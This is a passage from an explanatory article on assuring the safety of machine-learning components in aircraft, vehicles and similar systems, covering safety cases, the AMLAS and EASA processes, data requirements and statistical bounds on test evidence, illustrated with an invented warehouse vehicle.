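# Safety assurance over the life of machine-learning systems, from supervised to online learning

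## Learned components, safety cases and the kinds of learning

Safety assurance means justifying, with reasons and evidence, that a machine's risks are acceptable. Engineers do it for aircraft, reactors, railways and medical devices, which are safety-critical because a failure could kill someone or destroy valuable property. People used to write every instruction that such machines followed, but many machines now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A learned component may find pedestrians in a camera image, flag an unusual vibration in an engine or choose a steering angle.

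The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Nobody can explain a trained neural network that fully. The evidence engineers can provide instead depends on how the component learned and whether it is still learning.

### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For a hypothetical driverless vehicle that carries crates through a warehouse where people also walk, one hazard would be rolling towards a worker it has not detected. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to keep a risk acceptable. For example, the vehicle might have to stop at least half a metre short of any person in its path.

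Verification checks that the system meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. Testing the brakes with a tape measure is verification. Deciding whether half a metre is enough, and whether "in its path" covers a worker who steps out from behind a rack, is validation. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) warn in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean the repeated scoring of a model during training, which the development team uses to tune the training procedure. A model can pass that kind of validation without anyone having considered what its users need.

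A safety case pulls these pieces together. UK defence guidance, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In its simplest form it has three steps, here with invented figures:

- Claim: in a dry, lit aisle, the invented vehicle stops at least half a metre short of a person standing in its path.
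- Argument: the vehicle never exceeds 1.5 metres a second, and its camera system detects a standing person at 4 metres or more. The vehicle covers 0.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the brakes act, then 1.2 metres while braking. That uses 1.8 of the 4 metres and leaves 2.2.
- Evidence: records from the speed limiter, timing measurements, brake tests with the heaviest load, and test results for the camera system's detection range.

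The middle step is easy to neglect. Brake tests don't show that people are safe until someone connects stopping distance to detection distance. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* acknowledges that many military safety cases had become stores of evidence with nothing linking them to a claim. It cites the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

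Industry used safety cases before it used machine learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They spread after Britain's 1974 workplace safety law, which set goals and left operators to work out how to meet them. Earlier rules had prescribed particular fixes after each accident. The offshore oil industry followed in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry into the fire wanted operators to demonstrate, first of all to themselves, that their activities were safe. It also insisted that a safety case is not a one-off exercise. An operator maintains the safety case from the first concept until the machine is scrapped, and a safety case report describes it only as it stands on one date.

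### Why tracing code to requirements fails

In the invented stopping argument, the braking distance comes from physics and designed parts, but the 4-metre detection range comes from a learned component, for which a long-standing engineering habit no longer works.

Aircraft engineers practise traceability. They begin with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system from them, then for each item of software or hardware, and finally write the code. At every level they can explain why the lower requirement serves the higher one. An inspector can trace a line such as "if the gap is below the stopping distance, apply the brakes" back to the hazard it addresses, and can ask why any line that serves no requirement is there.

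A neural network has no such line. It turns an image into an answer by multiplying and adding thousands, often millions, of numbers called weights. No single weight represents "person", and no engineer chose its value. According to the FAA, training breaks the links in the chain, and the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network directly because the lowest-level requirements are the network itself. Ordinary traceability still works for the software that carries out the multiplications, but only as far up as the description of the network.

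Test coverage is also less useful for neural networks. In conventional software, coverage measures the share of the code that tests have run, and code that no test reaches points to a missing test or a function nobody asked for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore score 100%, and testers learn almost nothing from that score about untested cases. They add that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, contrary to the common view that networks are erratic, but that its logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from anything a person wrote down.

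Much of the requirement that is missing from the code is in the data. Ashmore and colleagues state that the training data encode the requirements that the model should embody. Suppose the camera system in the invented vehicle overlooks workers in white overalls. An engineer might find out why by counting the white overalls in the training images, but not by reading the system's weights.

Sources disagree about how much of the old framework this undoes. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the requirement-driven certification framework unsuitable for systems developed from data. The FAA expects its top-level rules to remain adequate, since they require only that equipment performs its intended function and that the designer keeps the effects of failures acceptable. But it finds the detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. The FAA's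 division seems more useful, because "Do not run into people" is a meaningful and testable requirement however the detector was developed, and the problems start in the detailed guidance.

### Where the training signal comes from

All training adjusts a model's parameters (in a neural network, mainly its weights) in response to a signal about what counts as better. The kinds of learning are usually classified by the source of that signal.

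In supervised learning, each training example is labeled with the correct answer. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives the standard example of images of handwritten digits labeled from 0 to 9.

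Unsupervised learning finds regularities in data without using labels. A clustering method, for example, divides a data set into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group lie close together by some measure of distance.

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled one. One common method is pseudo-labelling, in which a model trained on the labelled examples assigns labels to the rest, and training continues on both. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning treats semi-supervised learning as a mixture with soft boundaries, while the international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) lists it as a separate concept. The separate name is useful for safety because some of the labels treated as correct in training now come from a model rather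 than a person.

In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, a number that scores the effects of actions. The thing being trained is a policy, a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. The formal setting has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

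R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

up to some time horizon. No one supplies the correct action at any step. An action that earns little now may be right because of where it leads, and this sets a policy apart from a classifier that handles one image at a time.

### Whether learning stops before use

None of these names fixes when learning ends. Much neural-network training consists of repeating one small step:

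θ′ = θ + ηg

Here θ stands for all the parameters, η for the step size, and g for the direction of improvement that the training signal indicates. Labels, data patterns and rewards give different ways of computing g. Whichever is used, developers decide separately whether to run the step again after the model goes into use.

If training ends before the model is used, the model is frozen. EASA calls this offline learning. In online learning, the parameters keep changing with data from operation. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. The designer of a frozen model may collect operational data, train a new version and install it, and the FAA still counts the model as learned so long as each version goes through safety assurance before release. If a component changes itself in operation, nobody has the chance to assess each version.

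The table pairs each source of signal with both answers, using real products and systems.

| Training signal | Learning stops before use | Learning continues in use |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (supervised) | Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser for pilots | The junk-mail filter in Mozilla Thunderbird, which learns from messages the user marks |
| A few labels and much unlabelled data (semi-supervised) | AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure predictor trained on measured structures and on an earlier model's confident predictions | Apple's Face ID, which adds later scans to the owner's enrolled face |
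| Patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised) | NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, which groups records of normal operation and flags readings that fit no group | Background models in fixed security cameras, which keep relearning the empty scene |
| Reward (reinforcement) | Loon's steering controller for stratospheric balloons | Microsoft's choice of stories for the MSN home page, adjusted from readers' clicks |

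The Collins function is the most instructive entry for safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a compact neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose it as a trial. The function only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision, and it is at level D on aviation's five-level scale of design assurance, which applies when a failure would have minor effects. The FAA agreed on a means of compliance that did not lower the assurance requirements, even though the network is only a small part of a larger system.

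Face ID fits its cell only loosely, because the stored record of the face changes while the network that processes faces stays fixed between software updates. The mistakes in the right-hand column do little harm, such as a lost email, a passcode prompt, a false motion alert or a dull headline. The two questions are logically independent, but not every pairing is equally practical. A supervised model can go on learning in use only if someone or something keeps supplying correct answers, as Thunderbird's users do when they mark their mail. In aviation, the FAA still treats learning in operation as a research topic.

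### Two meanings of "offline" and "online"

The FAA avoids the terms "off-line" and "on-line" because readers may think of an Internet connection. A worse confusion is that each term has two meanings within the field. EASA uses "offline learning" to mean training that ends before use, while offline *reinforcement* learning means training a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying any new actions. "Online" can describe a model that changes during operation, or a policy that gathers new experience during training by trying actions and observing the results.

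The training of Loon's balloon controller counts as online or offline depending on the definition. Its policy was trained in a simulator by choosing actions and learning from their results, which reinforcement-learning researchers call online training. Loon then flew it with fixed parameters, so under EASA's definition this was offline learning with a frozen model.

A system trained by offline reinforcement learning can also be learning AI under the FAA's test. For example, a delivery robot might record its own trips, run an offline reinforcement-learning procedure on those records every night, and load the result each morning without human review. The procedure never tries a new action during training, but the robot counts as learning AI because its behaviour keeps changing in the field, outside its designer's direct control. "Offline" on a data sheet is therefore ambiguous unless the supplier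 says whether it means that training uses only recorded data or that training has ended.

### The invented warehouse vehicle

The invented vehicle has a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. Its operating domain, the declared set of conditions in which it is meant to work, is a single-storey warehouse with a dry concrete floor and working lights, shared with forklift trucks and people on foot.

A camera detector finds people, forklifts and pallets. Its engineers first trained it on images labelled by hand, so it began as a supervised component. The warehouse cameras produce far more images than anyone can label, so the engineers used this first version to assign pseudo-labels to a large batch of extra images. They then trained the final version on both sets, which makes it semi-supervised.

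An unsupervised anomaly detector runs beside it. The detector learned from unlabelled images of ordinary shifts and gives a high score to any scene unlike them, such as one with smoke or a burst sack of flour. It does not identify objects as people or pallets.

A navigation policy takes the camera detector's output and the vehicle's position and speed, and chooses how to steer and how fast to go. Its makers can train it by letting it practise in a simulated warehouse, with rewards for prompt deliveries and penalties for collisions and near misses, or by using records of people driving similar carts. If the policy learns from the records to copy what the driver did in each situation, the recorded action serves as a label and the training is supervised. If the training procedure instead scores the recorded outcomes with a reward and searches for better choices than the drivers made, it is offline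 reinforcement learning.

All of these parts are frozen when the invented vehicle enters service, but its operator would like the navigation policy to keep learning from reward. Racks move, floors wear and forklift traffic changes with the season, and a policy that kept adjusting might cope better than one that waits for the next release. Nobody has yet decided whether to allow this. If they do, the policy will move from the left-hand column of the table to the right, with the same reward it had in the simulator.

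## One assurance process and the assumptions built into it

The invented vehicle's engineers first need a way to argue that the parts that have stopped learning are safe, whether or not its navigation policy goes on learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York, gives a detailed method with six stages that run alongside the development of a learned component. Each stage ends with a template argument, which the engineers fill in for their own system, and the completed arguments together make up the component's safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage and works through the method for a stop-sign detector in a driverless car.

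Aviation bodies have drawn up similar processes. Like the York group, they mostly had in mind models that learn from labelled examples and are then frozen.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole machine, which ordinary hazard analysis has to supply.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
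| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and results of a check that they are the right ones | The model satisfies the allocated requirements, because it meets a valid translation of them |
| 3. Data management | The model requirements | Data requirements with a justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
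| 4. Model learning | Model requirements, development data, internal test data | The chosen model, its internal test results, a log of design decisions | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | Model requirements, the model, verification data | Verification results and a record of how the team obtained them | The model meets each of its requirements |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, its environment and the target computer | A log of deployment assumptions, a check of the target computer, integration test results | The allocated requirements still hold once the component runs in the real system |

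The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the model fails in poor light, the team may have to collect more images, train again or rewrite a requirement.

Scoping comes first because a detector's safety depends on the system around it. A person the detector misses may come to no harm if a laser scanner would stop the vehicle anyway. Hawkins and colleagues therefore let engineers demand less of a learned component when a conventional part or an attentive person backs it up. The scoping argument also records the assumption that the hazard analysis found the right requirements. If the analysis overlooked a hazard, engineers may complete all six stages perfectly without discovering it.

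### From a hazard to seven pixels

This example uses the first version of the invented vehicle's camera detector, which learned only from images that people had labelled. All the figures are invented. The hazard is again an undetected worker, and the system requirement is the half-metre stopping gap.

To the 1.8 metres that the vehicle needs to stop, its engineers add the half-metre gap and 0.2 metres for errors in judging distance:

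1.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.5 metres

So the vehicle must react before a person is 2.5 metres away. If the detector can detect people from 4 metres, the vehicle has 1.5 metres to spare, which it covers in one second at top speed. In that second, a camera that records ten frames a second gives the detector ten chances to report the person. The engineers allocate this requirement to the detector: when a person stands in the vehicle's path between 4 and 2.5 metres away, it must report them in at least 95% of frames and estimate their distance to within 0.2 metres. They also limit false alarms, since a forklift may run into the back of a vehicle that halts for no reason.

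Paterson and colleagues set similar requirements for detecting stop signs. Their detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The York method now requires a translation, because a neural network that reads images has no notion of metres. It draws boxes around groups of pixels. Suppose the vehicle's camera sits one metre above the floor and its lens gives

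distance in metres = 600 / y

where y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the person's feet. At 4 metres, y is 150. If the model draws the bottom of the box 7 pixels too high, y becomes 143 and the vehicle puts the person at 4.2 metres, which uses up the whole allowance. Closer in, the same slip matters less. The model requirement is therefore that, in at least 95% of images of a person 2.5 to 4 metres away in the vehicle's path, the model draws a box labelled "person" whose lower edge lies within 7 pixels of the feet.

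Hawkins and colleagues call this a performance requirement. They also insist on robustness requirements, which concern inputs that are similar to the training data but not the same. For the vehicle, the 95% must hold separately for each light level, posture, type of clothing and degree of concealment in the operating domain.

Somebody then has to check that the translated requirements keep the original meaning. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector meets the requirements exactly and see whether the vehicle hits anyone. If it does, the requirements are wrong, no matter how well the real model scores.

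The published stop-sign example is weaker at this step because it replaces the three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so it can hide a high rate of one kind of error. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show that a model reaching this score also meets all three original requirements. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned against relying on a single measure, and separate limits on each kind of error seem safer.

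### Data, training and tests

The data stage turns the model requirements into four kinds of requirements for the images. Relevance means that the images resemble what the vehicle's camera will record, including the height it records from. Accuracy concerns the labels, so the people who draw the boxes need a rule for marking a worker's feet when a pallet hides them. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and completeness is whether the data cover the variations in the operating domain.

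Covering every combination of conditions in the data soon becomes unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that must read 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of concealment, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light early-morning rain. They don't expect a team to fill every gap, but the team must know where the gaps are and explain why they are tolerable.

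The team makes three data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and use the internal test data to compare candidate models. Other people gather the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep it hidden from the developers. If developers knew that the model had missed a crouching worker in one photograph, they could train it to detect that worker without making it any better at detecting crouching workers in general.

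Verification can include mathematical proof as well as tests. A typical proof shows that changing an image by less than some amount ε doesn't alter the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this may be of little use to an engineer, who can know that pixel changes below 0.06 are harmless and still know almost nothing about how the model handles rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which lets ε stand for an amount of fog. In their illustration, the detector falls below its required score once ε exceeds 0.5, and the engineer can compare that figure with the fog expected on the road. However, the proof covers only the images in the verification set and relies on a mathematical model of fog.

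Deployment can undo some of this work, because a small on-board computer may need a version of the model that stores its weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification on the actual device. They also record what the developers assumed about sensors, software libraries and likely inputs, so that engineers know what to monitor in use.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the aircraft. EASA turns the V into a W by adding a cycle for data and training in the middle, and calls the result learning assurance.

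1. Engineers write requirements for the learned part and its data, and specialists review them.
2. They collect, label and prepare the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of model, the cost function and the acceptable levels of error.
4. They train candidate models and compare them on the validation set.
5. They verify the trained model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
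6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, and conventional testing takes over from there.

Engineers can test at the middle peak to see whether the model learned the wrong thing, and again after conversion to see whether a good model got worse when it was converted for the aircraft. If they tested only once, at the end, they could not tell which had happened.

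EASA warns that if the team changes the data or the training after a failed test at step 5, the test set may no longer be independent and the team may need a new one. The York method reduces this problem by holding back an extra set for verification, which developers do not see even if the model repeatedly fails the internal test.

EASA also defines the operating domain twice, once for the whole system and once, in finer detail, for the learned part. The second definition includes conditions that matter only to a sensor, such as contrast, or blur from vibration. For the invented vehicle, "working lights" would become a range of brightness in the image. These ranges then determine which data the team must collect. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, find that EASA gives little guidance on getting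 from the first definition to the second, and offer tables and procedures for doing so. They tried these on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a huge store of precomputed advice, and defined the domain in more detail than earlier work on the same problem had. The added detail helps with collecting data, but they don't claim that their steps form a complete assurance case. MLEAP, a research project that EASA managed, has proposed a development pipeline as a practical version of the whole W.

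### The machine learning constituent

The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint aviation standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The August 2025 draft is built around the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure each constituent as a single unit. A constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or be part of a single piece.

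In the vehicle, the constituent would be the neural network plus the software that crops and rescales each camera image. This boundary is well chosen because a fault in rescaling could make every worker look too small to detect, even if the network's weights hadn't changed since the engineers verified them. Existing standards still apply outside the boundary.

The York method, EASA's W and the draft standard follow the same outline. Engineers derive requirements for the learned part from the safety of the whole system, set requirements for the data, check the finished model against measurable targets and then return to ordinary engineering. All three also assume that training ends before the model is used.

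The York method ends in a safety case, whereas the aviation documents list objectives for a developer to meet. The draft standard's first issue covers only supervised learning. EASA's second issue also covers unsupervised learning, but only for low-criticality functions. The third issue, which EASA (2026) put out for comment, adds reinforcement learning. Researchers have also adapted the York method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL.

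### Five assumptions

The common process depends on five conditions that a supervised, frozen model roughly meets and other components may not.

The data stage needs a fixed dataset that engineers can inspect, count and divide. A policy that learns by practice has no fixed dataset, because its actions determine which data it collects. For example, a policy that avoids the narrow aisles gathers no data about them. When the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, it reworded an objective that mentioned "training, test and verification data" because the phrase implied supervised learning.

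A test score also needs known correct answers, and the labels people provide are less reliable than they look. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists agreed on each label together instead of taking a majority vote. For unsupervised learning, EASA requires labels only on the test set, but people still have to supply them. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward in place of correct answers.

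Then the test cases must come from the conditions of use. EASA asks developers for a bound on how far performance can fall between training and operation, of the form

P(|E_use − E_train| < ε) > 1 − δ

E_train is the error on the training data, E_use is the expected error in operation, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The probability is over training sets drawn from the same range of inputs that the model will meet in use. If the two ranges differ, the bound no longer applies. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

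EASA wants the test set to be representative, while Paterson and colleagues at York want the verification set to contain more difficult cases than a representative set would. Both are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Suppose the invented detector finds 99% of people in normal light and 91% in dim light. It scores 95% on a verification set split evenly between the two, but finds 98.2% of people in a warehouse that is dim for a tenth of the time. To estimate how often the vehicle will miss someone, a team has to weight the results by how common each condition is.

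The process also assumes that an engineer can judge outputs one at a time. This is difficult even with a camera. At ten frames a second, a vehicle that braked on every detection would brake needlessly about every ten seconds if 1% of frames held a false alarm, so designers combine frames. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is meant to be right 80% of the time and which follows the majority result from several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. If the five frames are always right or wrong together, the figure stays at 80%. Suppose 5% of the test images show workers in white overalls, and the vehicle's detector misses all of them and nobody else. It passes the 95% requirement but can then miss such a worker ten times in a row, so the requirement has to hold for each type of clothing separately.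 Judging outputs one at a time is even harder for a navigation policy, because the value of an action depends on where it leads.

Finally, the model must be frozen. Verification results apply to one particular set of parameters, so they don't cover a model that has been updated in use. EASA has developers confirm that their system cannot learn online.

| Kind of learning | Fixed dataset | Known correct answers | Tests drawn from conditions of use | Outputs judged one at a time | Frozen model |
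|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, offline | Holds | Holds, if the labels are right | Holds, if the sampling is sound | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Unsupervised, offline | Holds | Breaks, unless people label a test set | Can hold, but is harder to show | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Semi-supervised, offline | Holds | Partly breaks: a model supplied some labels | Holds, if people labelled a sound test sample | Mostly holds | Holds |
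| Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Breaks: the policy's actions create the data | Breaks: there is only a reward | Breaks where the simulator differs from reality | Breaks | Holds |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Holds | Breaks: there is only a reward | Breaks: the records show where earlier drivers went | Breaks | Holds |
| Online learning, from any signal | Breaks | Depends on the signal; answers may come late or never | Breaks if conditions drift after the test | Depends on the task | Breaks |

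Parts of the process remain useful even when one of its assumptions fails. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applied the York method to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The team struggled with scoping and requirements because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain, but clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatments and turned them into constraints, some of which applied during training. These early stages depend on hazards, which are the same however the component learned. The data, training and verification stages need different evidence for each kind of learning.

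### Following a process and having a safe product

The main objection to all such schemes is that following a process does not show that a product is safe. A team could complete every stage, file every log and still deploy a detector that cannot detect white overalls. The objection applies equally to AI-FSM, which extends industry's existing functional-safety procedures to AI.

Safety-case methods treat verification results differently from evidence about the development process. In the York templates, verification results have to support the claim that the model meets its requirements. Evidence about how the team handled its data and training attaches to that claim at marked points and only adds confidence in it. Hawkins and colleagues say that good data cannot guarantee a safe model, so on this view a full set of logs cannot make up for a failed test.

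The answer is sound but incomplete, because the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate when the component is learned. A score of 97% on hidden images is meaningful only if the images really were hidden and the labels were right, and both are facts about the process. Test results are therefore of little use without process evidence, although process evidence cannot replace them.

A system can also pass its tests without being safe. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues hold that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because a safety claim depends on the system, its surroundings and its hazards. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since the draft standard also takes its requirements from the system level. But Paterson and colleagues' position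 is the better guide when the thresholds turn out to be wrong. While a prostate-cancer diagnosis system was in use, engineers found a hazard that had been missed during design. The system could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased tissue. No accuracy target for the classification would have caught this, and the engineers returned to the hazard analysis after discovering it.

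Paterson and colleagues cite uses of their method in healthcare, cars and aerospace, including a wildfire alert system that went through all six stages. They present these as some evidence that engineers can apply the method, which is a weaker claim than saying it prevents accidents. They leave open how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify, on safety grounds, the properties they require of the data.

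## Evidence from labelled data in supervised learning

A frozen model trained on labelled examples comes closest to meeting the five assumptions of the common process. Even so, a good test score is weaker evidence than most people expect, and its strength depends on how the team chose, labelled and divided the data.

### From data properties to checks

The York method requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but these terms are too general to check directly. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues turned all four into specific requirements for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for a simulated car. They built SMIRK so that they could publish a complete safety case for other engineers to examine.

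| Property | One of SMIRK's requirements | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's camera | Reviewed the code that generates the images |
| Accuracy | The box around a pedestrian encloses the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary | Took positions from the simulator and inspected a sample by hand |
| Balance | The data represent both sexes and all ages fairly | Compared the shares with Swedish population and accident figures |
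| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Plotted the distances |

Software repeats some checks whenever the team adds images. It can flag a box that extends past the edge of an image, or a batch of night images whose colours don't match the rest.

Whether a dataset is balanced depends on what the team compares it with. Adult men are 39% of Sweden's population but account for 57% of its fatal pedestrian accidents. Borg and colleagues started from the accident figures and then raised the share of women to reduce possible bias, which gave them 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. A dataset with equal numbers in each class can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

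Completeness is the hardest of the four to measure. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project managed by EASA, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The consortium found no tool that could isolate even a few of them. An objective measure of completeness would require knowing everything that can happen in operation, so expert judgement is still needed.

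The consortium also found that the two aims conflict, because a model needs more examples of rare cases than a representative sample contains. In one experiment, it started with 60,000 pictures of clothing and added rotated and shifted copies. Test error fell until the training set reached 100,000 pictures, then rose. The consortium attributes the rise to the altered copies outnumbering the originals, so that the training data no longer resembled the test data.

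### Wrong labels and leaking test sets

A wrong label can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 test images for the invented vehicle's detector have wrong labels. A perfect detector would appear to fail 15 times, but an engineer who looked into those failures would soon find the cause. It is worse if the labeller and the detector both overlook a worker in dark clothes, because the test then counts the detector's answer as correct and the engineer has no failure to investigate.

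A second person should therefore label a random sample without seeing the first set of labels, and the sample should include images that the detector passed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest similar checks, such as requiring three people to agree on each label in satellite images of bush fires. SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, which has the position of every pedestrian, but even these can be misleading. In one image, the "correct" box extended far below the pedestrian's visible arm, probably because of a single visible pixel lower down, so a reasonable detection counted as an error.

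The test images must also be new to the model. If a team shuffles the frames of a video before dividing them, nearly identical frames end up in the training and test sets, and a model can score well by remembering them. The same happens if the team makes extra examples by rotating an X-ray a few degrees and then puts copies in both sets. Test images also stop being independent evidence once the team uses them to choose between candidate models, because the chosen model may have scored best on those images by luck.

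Borg and colleagues took several precautions. They kept frames from the same sequence together when they split the development data into about 80% for training and 20% for tuning. The simulator had only eight human figures, so they used three for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the model, ran that verification.

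### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the invented detector has a probability p of missing the person in an image drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the results are independent, its chance of passing n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

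p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 images without a miss, it gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one miss. The result doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. A single miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

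Suppose the team took 90 of those images at night, when no daylight comes through the warehouse roof. The detector passed all 90, but the bound for night work is 1 − 0.05^(1/90), or about 3.3%. A detector that missed one person in 40 at night would still have about a 10% chance of passing all 90. To support a bound of 0.1% at night, the team would need about 3,000 night images. If the vehicle did half its work at night, the overall bound of 0.1% would not apply either, because only 3% of the test images were taken at night.

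The same arithmetic applies to labels. A reviewer who checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes has shown only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

All of this requires each test to end in a pass or a fail, so a model that outputs a number needs an error threshold. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, uses an "exceedance rate", the share of outputs whose error is above a set limit. The work, carried out with Leonardo's helicopter division, applies this to a neural network in a system that helps pilots align with a runway. It proposes separate requirements for a global metric, a local metric and an operational tolerance, and the night images show why the local requirement is useful.

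### Why video frames count for less

At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames make five minutes of video. Suppose they show 60 workers crossing an aisle, each appearing in 50 frames. If a detector that misses a worker in one frame misses that worker in all 50, the test contains only 60 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 4.9%.

Real frames usually fall between the two extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

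n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of frames in each clip and r is the correlation between results within a clip, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for frames that always agree. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the 3,000 frames are worth about 278 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. But a test with no failures gives no estimate of how failures cluster, so the cautious choice is to count clips.

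### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the invented vehicle may miss no more than one person in 10 million encounters. To show this, the team would need 30 million independent encounters without a failure, which would take 57 years at one a minute, day and night. Guidance for large airliners expects a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that in the same way would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A simulator produces encounters faster than a real warehouse does, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated warehouse.

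Engineers get round this by combining components. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 10,000, both miss the same person only once in 10 million encounters, provided that their failures are independent. A team can test each rate separately. Independence is harder to establish, because black clothing in a dark aisle may cause both sensors to miss a person. The safety argument therefore depends on an assumption about common causes of failure, which engineers can at least investigate, instead of on an impossible test.

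Dalla Corte does not convert a model's exceedance rate into a probability of failure per flight hour, leaving that step to future work. The step matters because conventional aviation safety analysis uses such probabilities.

### Generalisation bounds

A test measures one finished model on data it has not seen. Engineers can sometimes calculate a generalisation bound, the limit that EASA asks for on the gap between training and operation, before training even starts. One that the MLEAP Consortium tried has this form:

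E_use ≤ E_train + √[(K + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is again the accepted chance of failure. K measures how far training has moved the model's parameters from a distribution that the engineers fixed beforehand. Strictly, both errors are averages over many slightly different versions of the network. The bound tightens with more data and loosens when training greatly changes a large network.

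The consortium calculated this bound for three aviation applications. The table gives the largest gap the bound allows between training and operation, as a multiple of each model's training loss.

| Application | Parameters | Bound before training | Bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for drones (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
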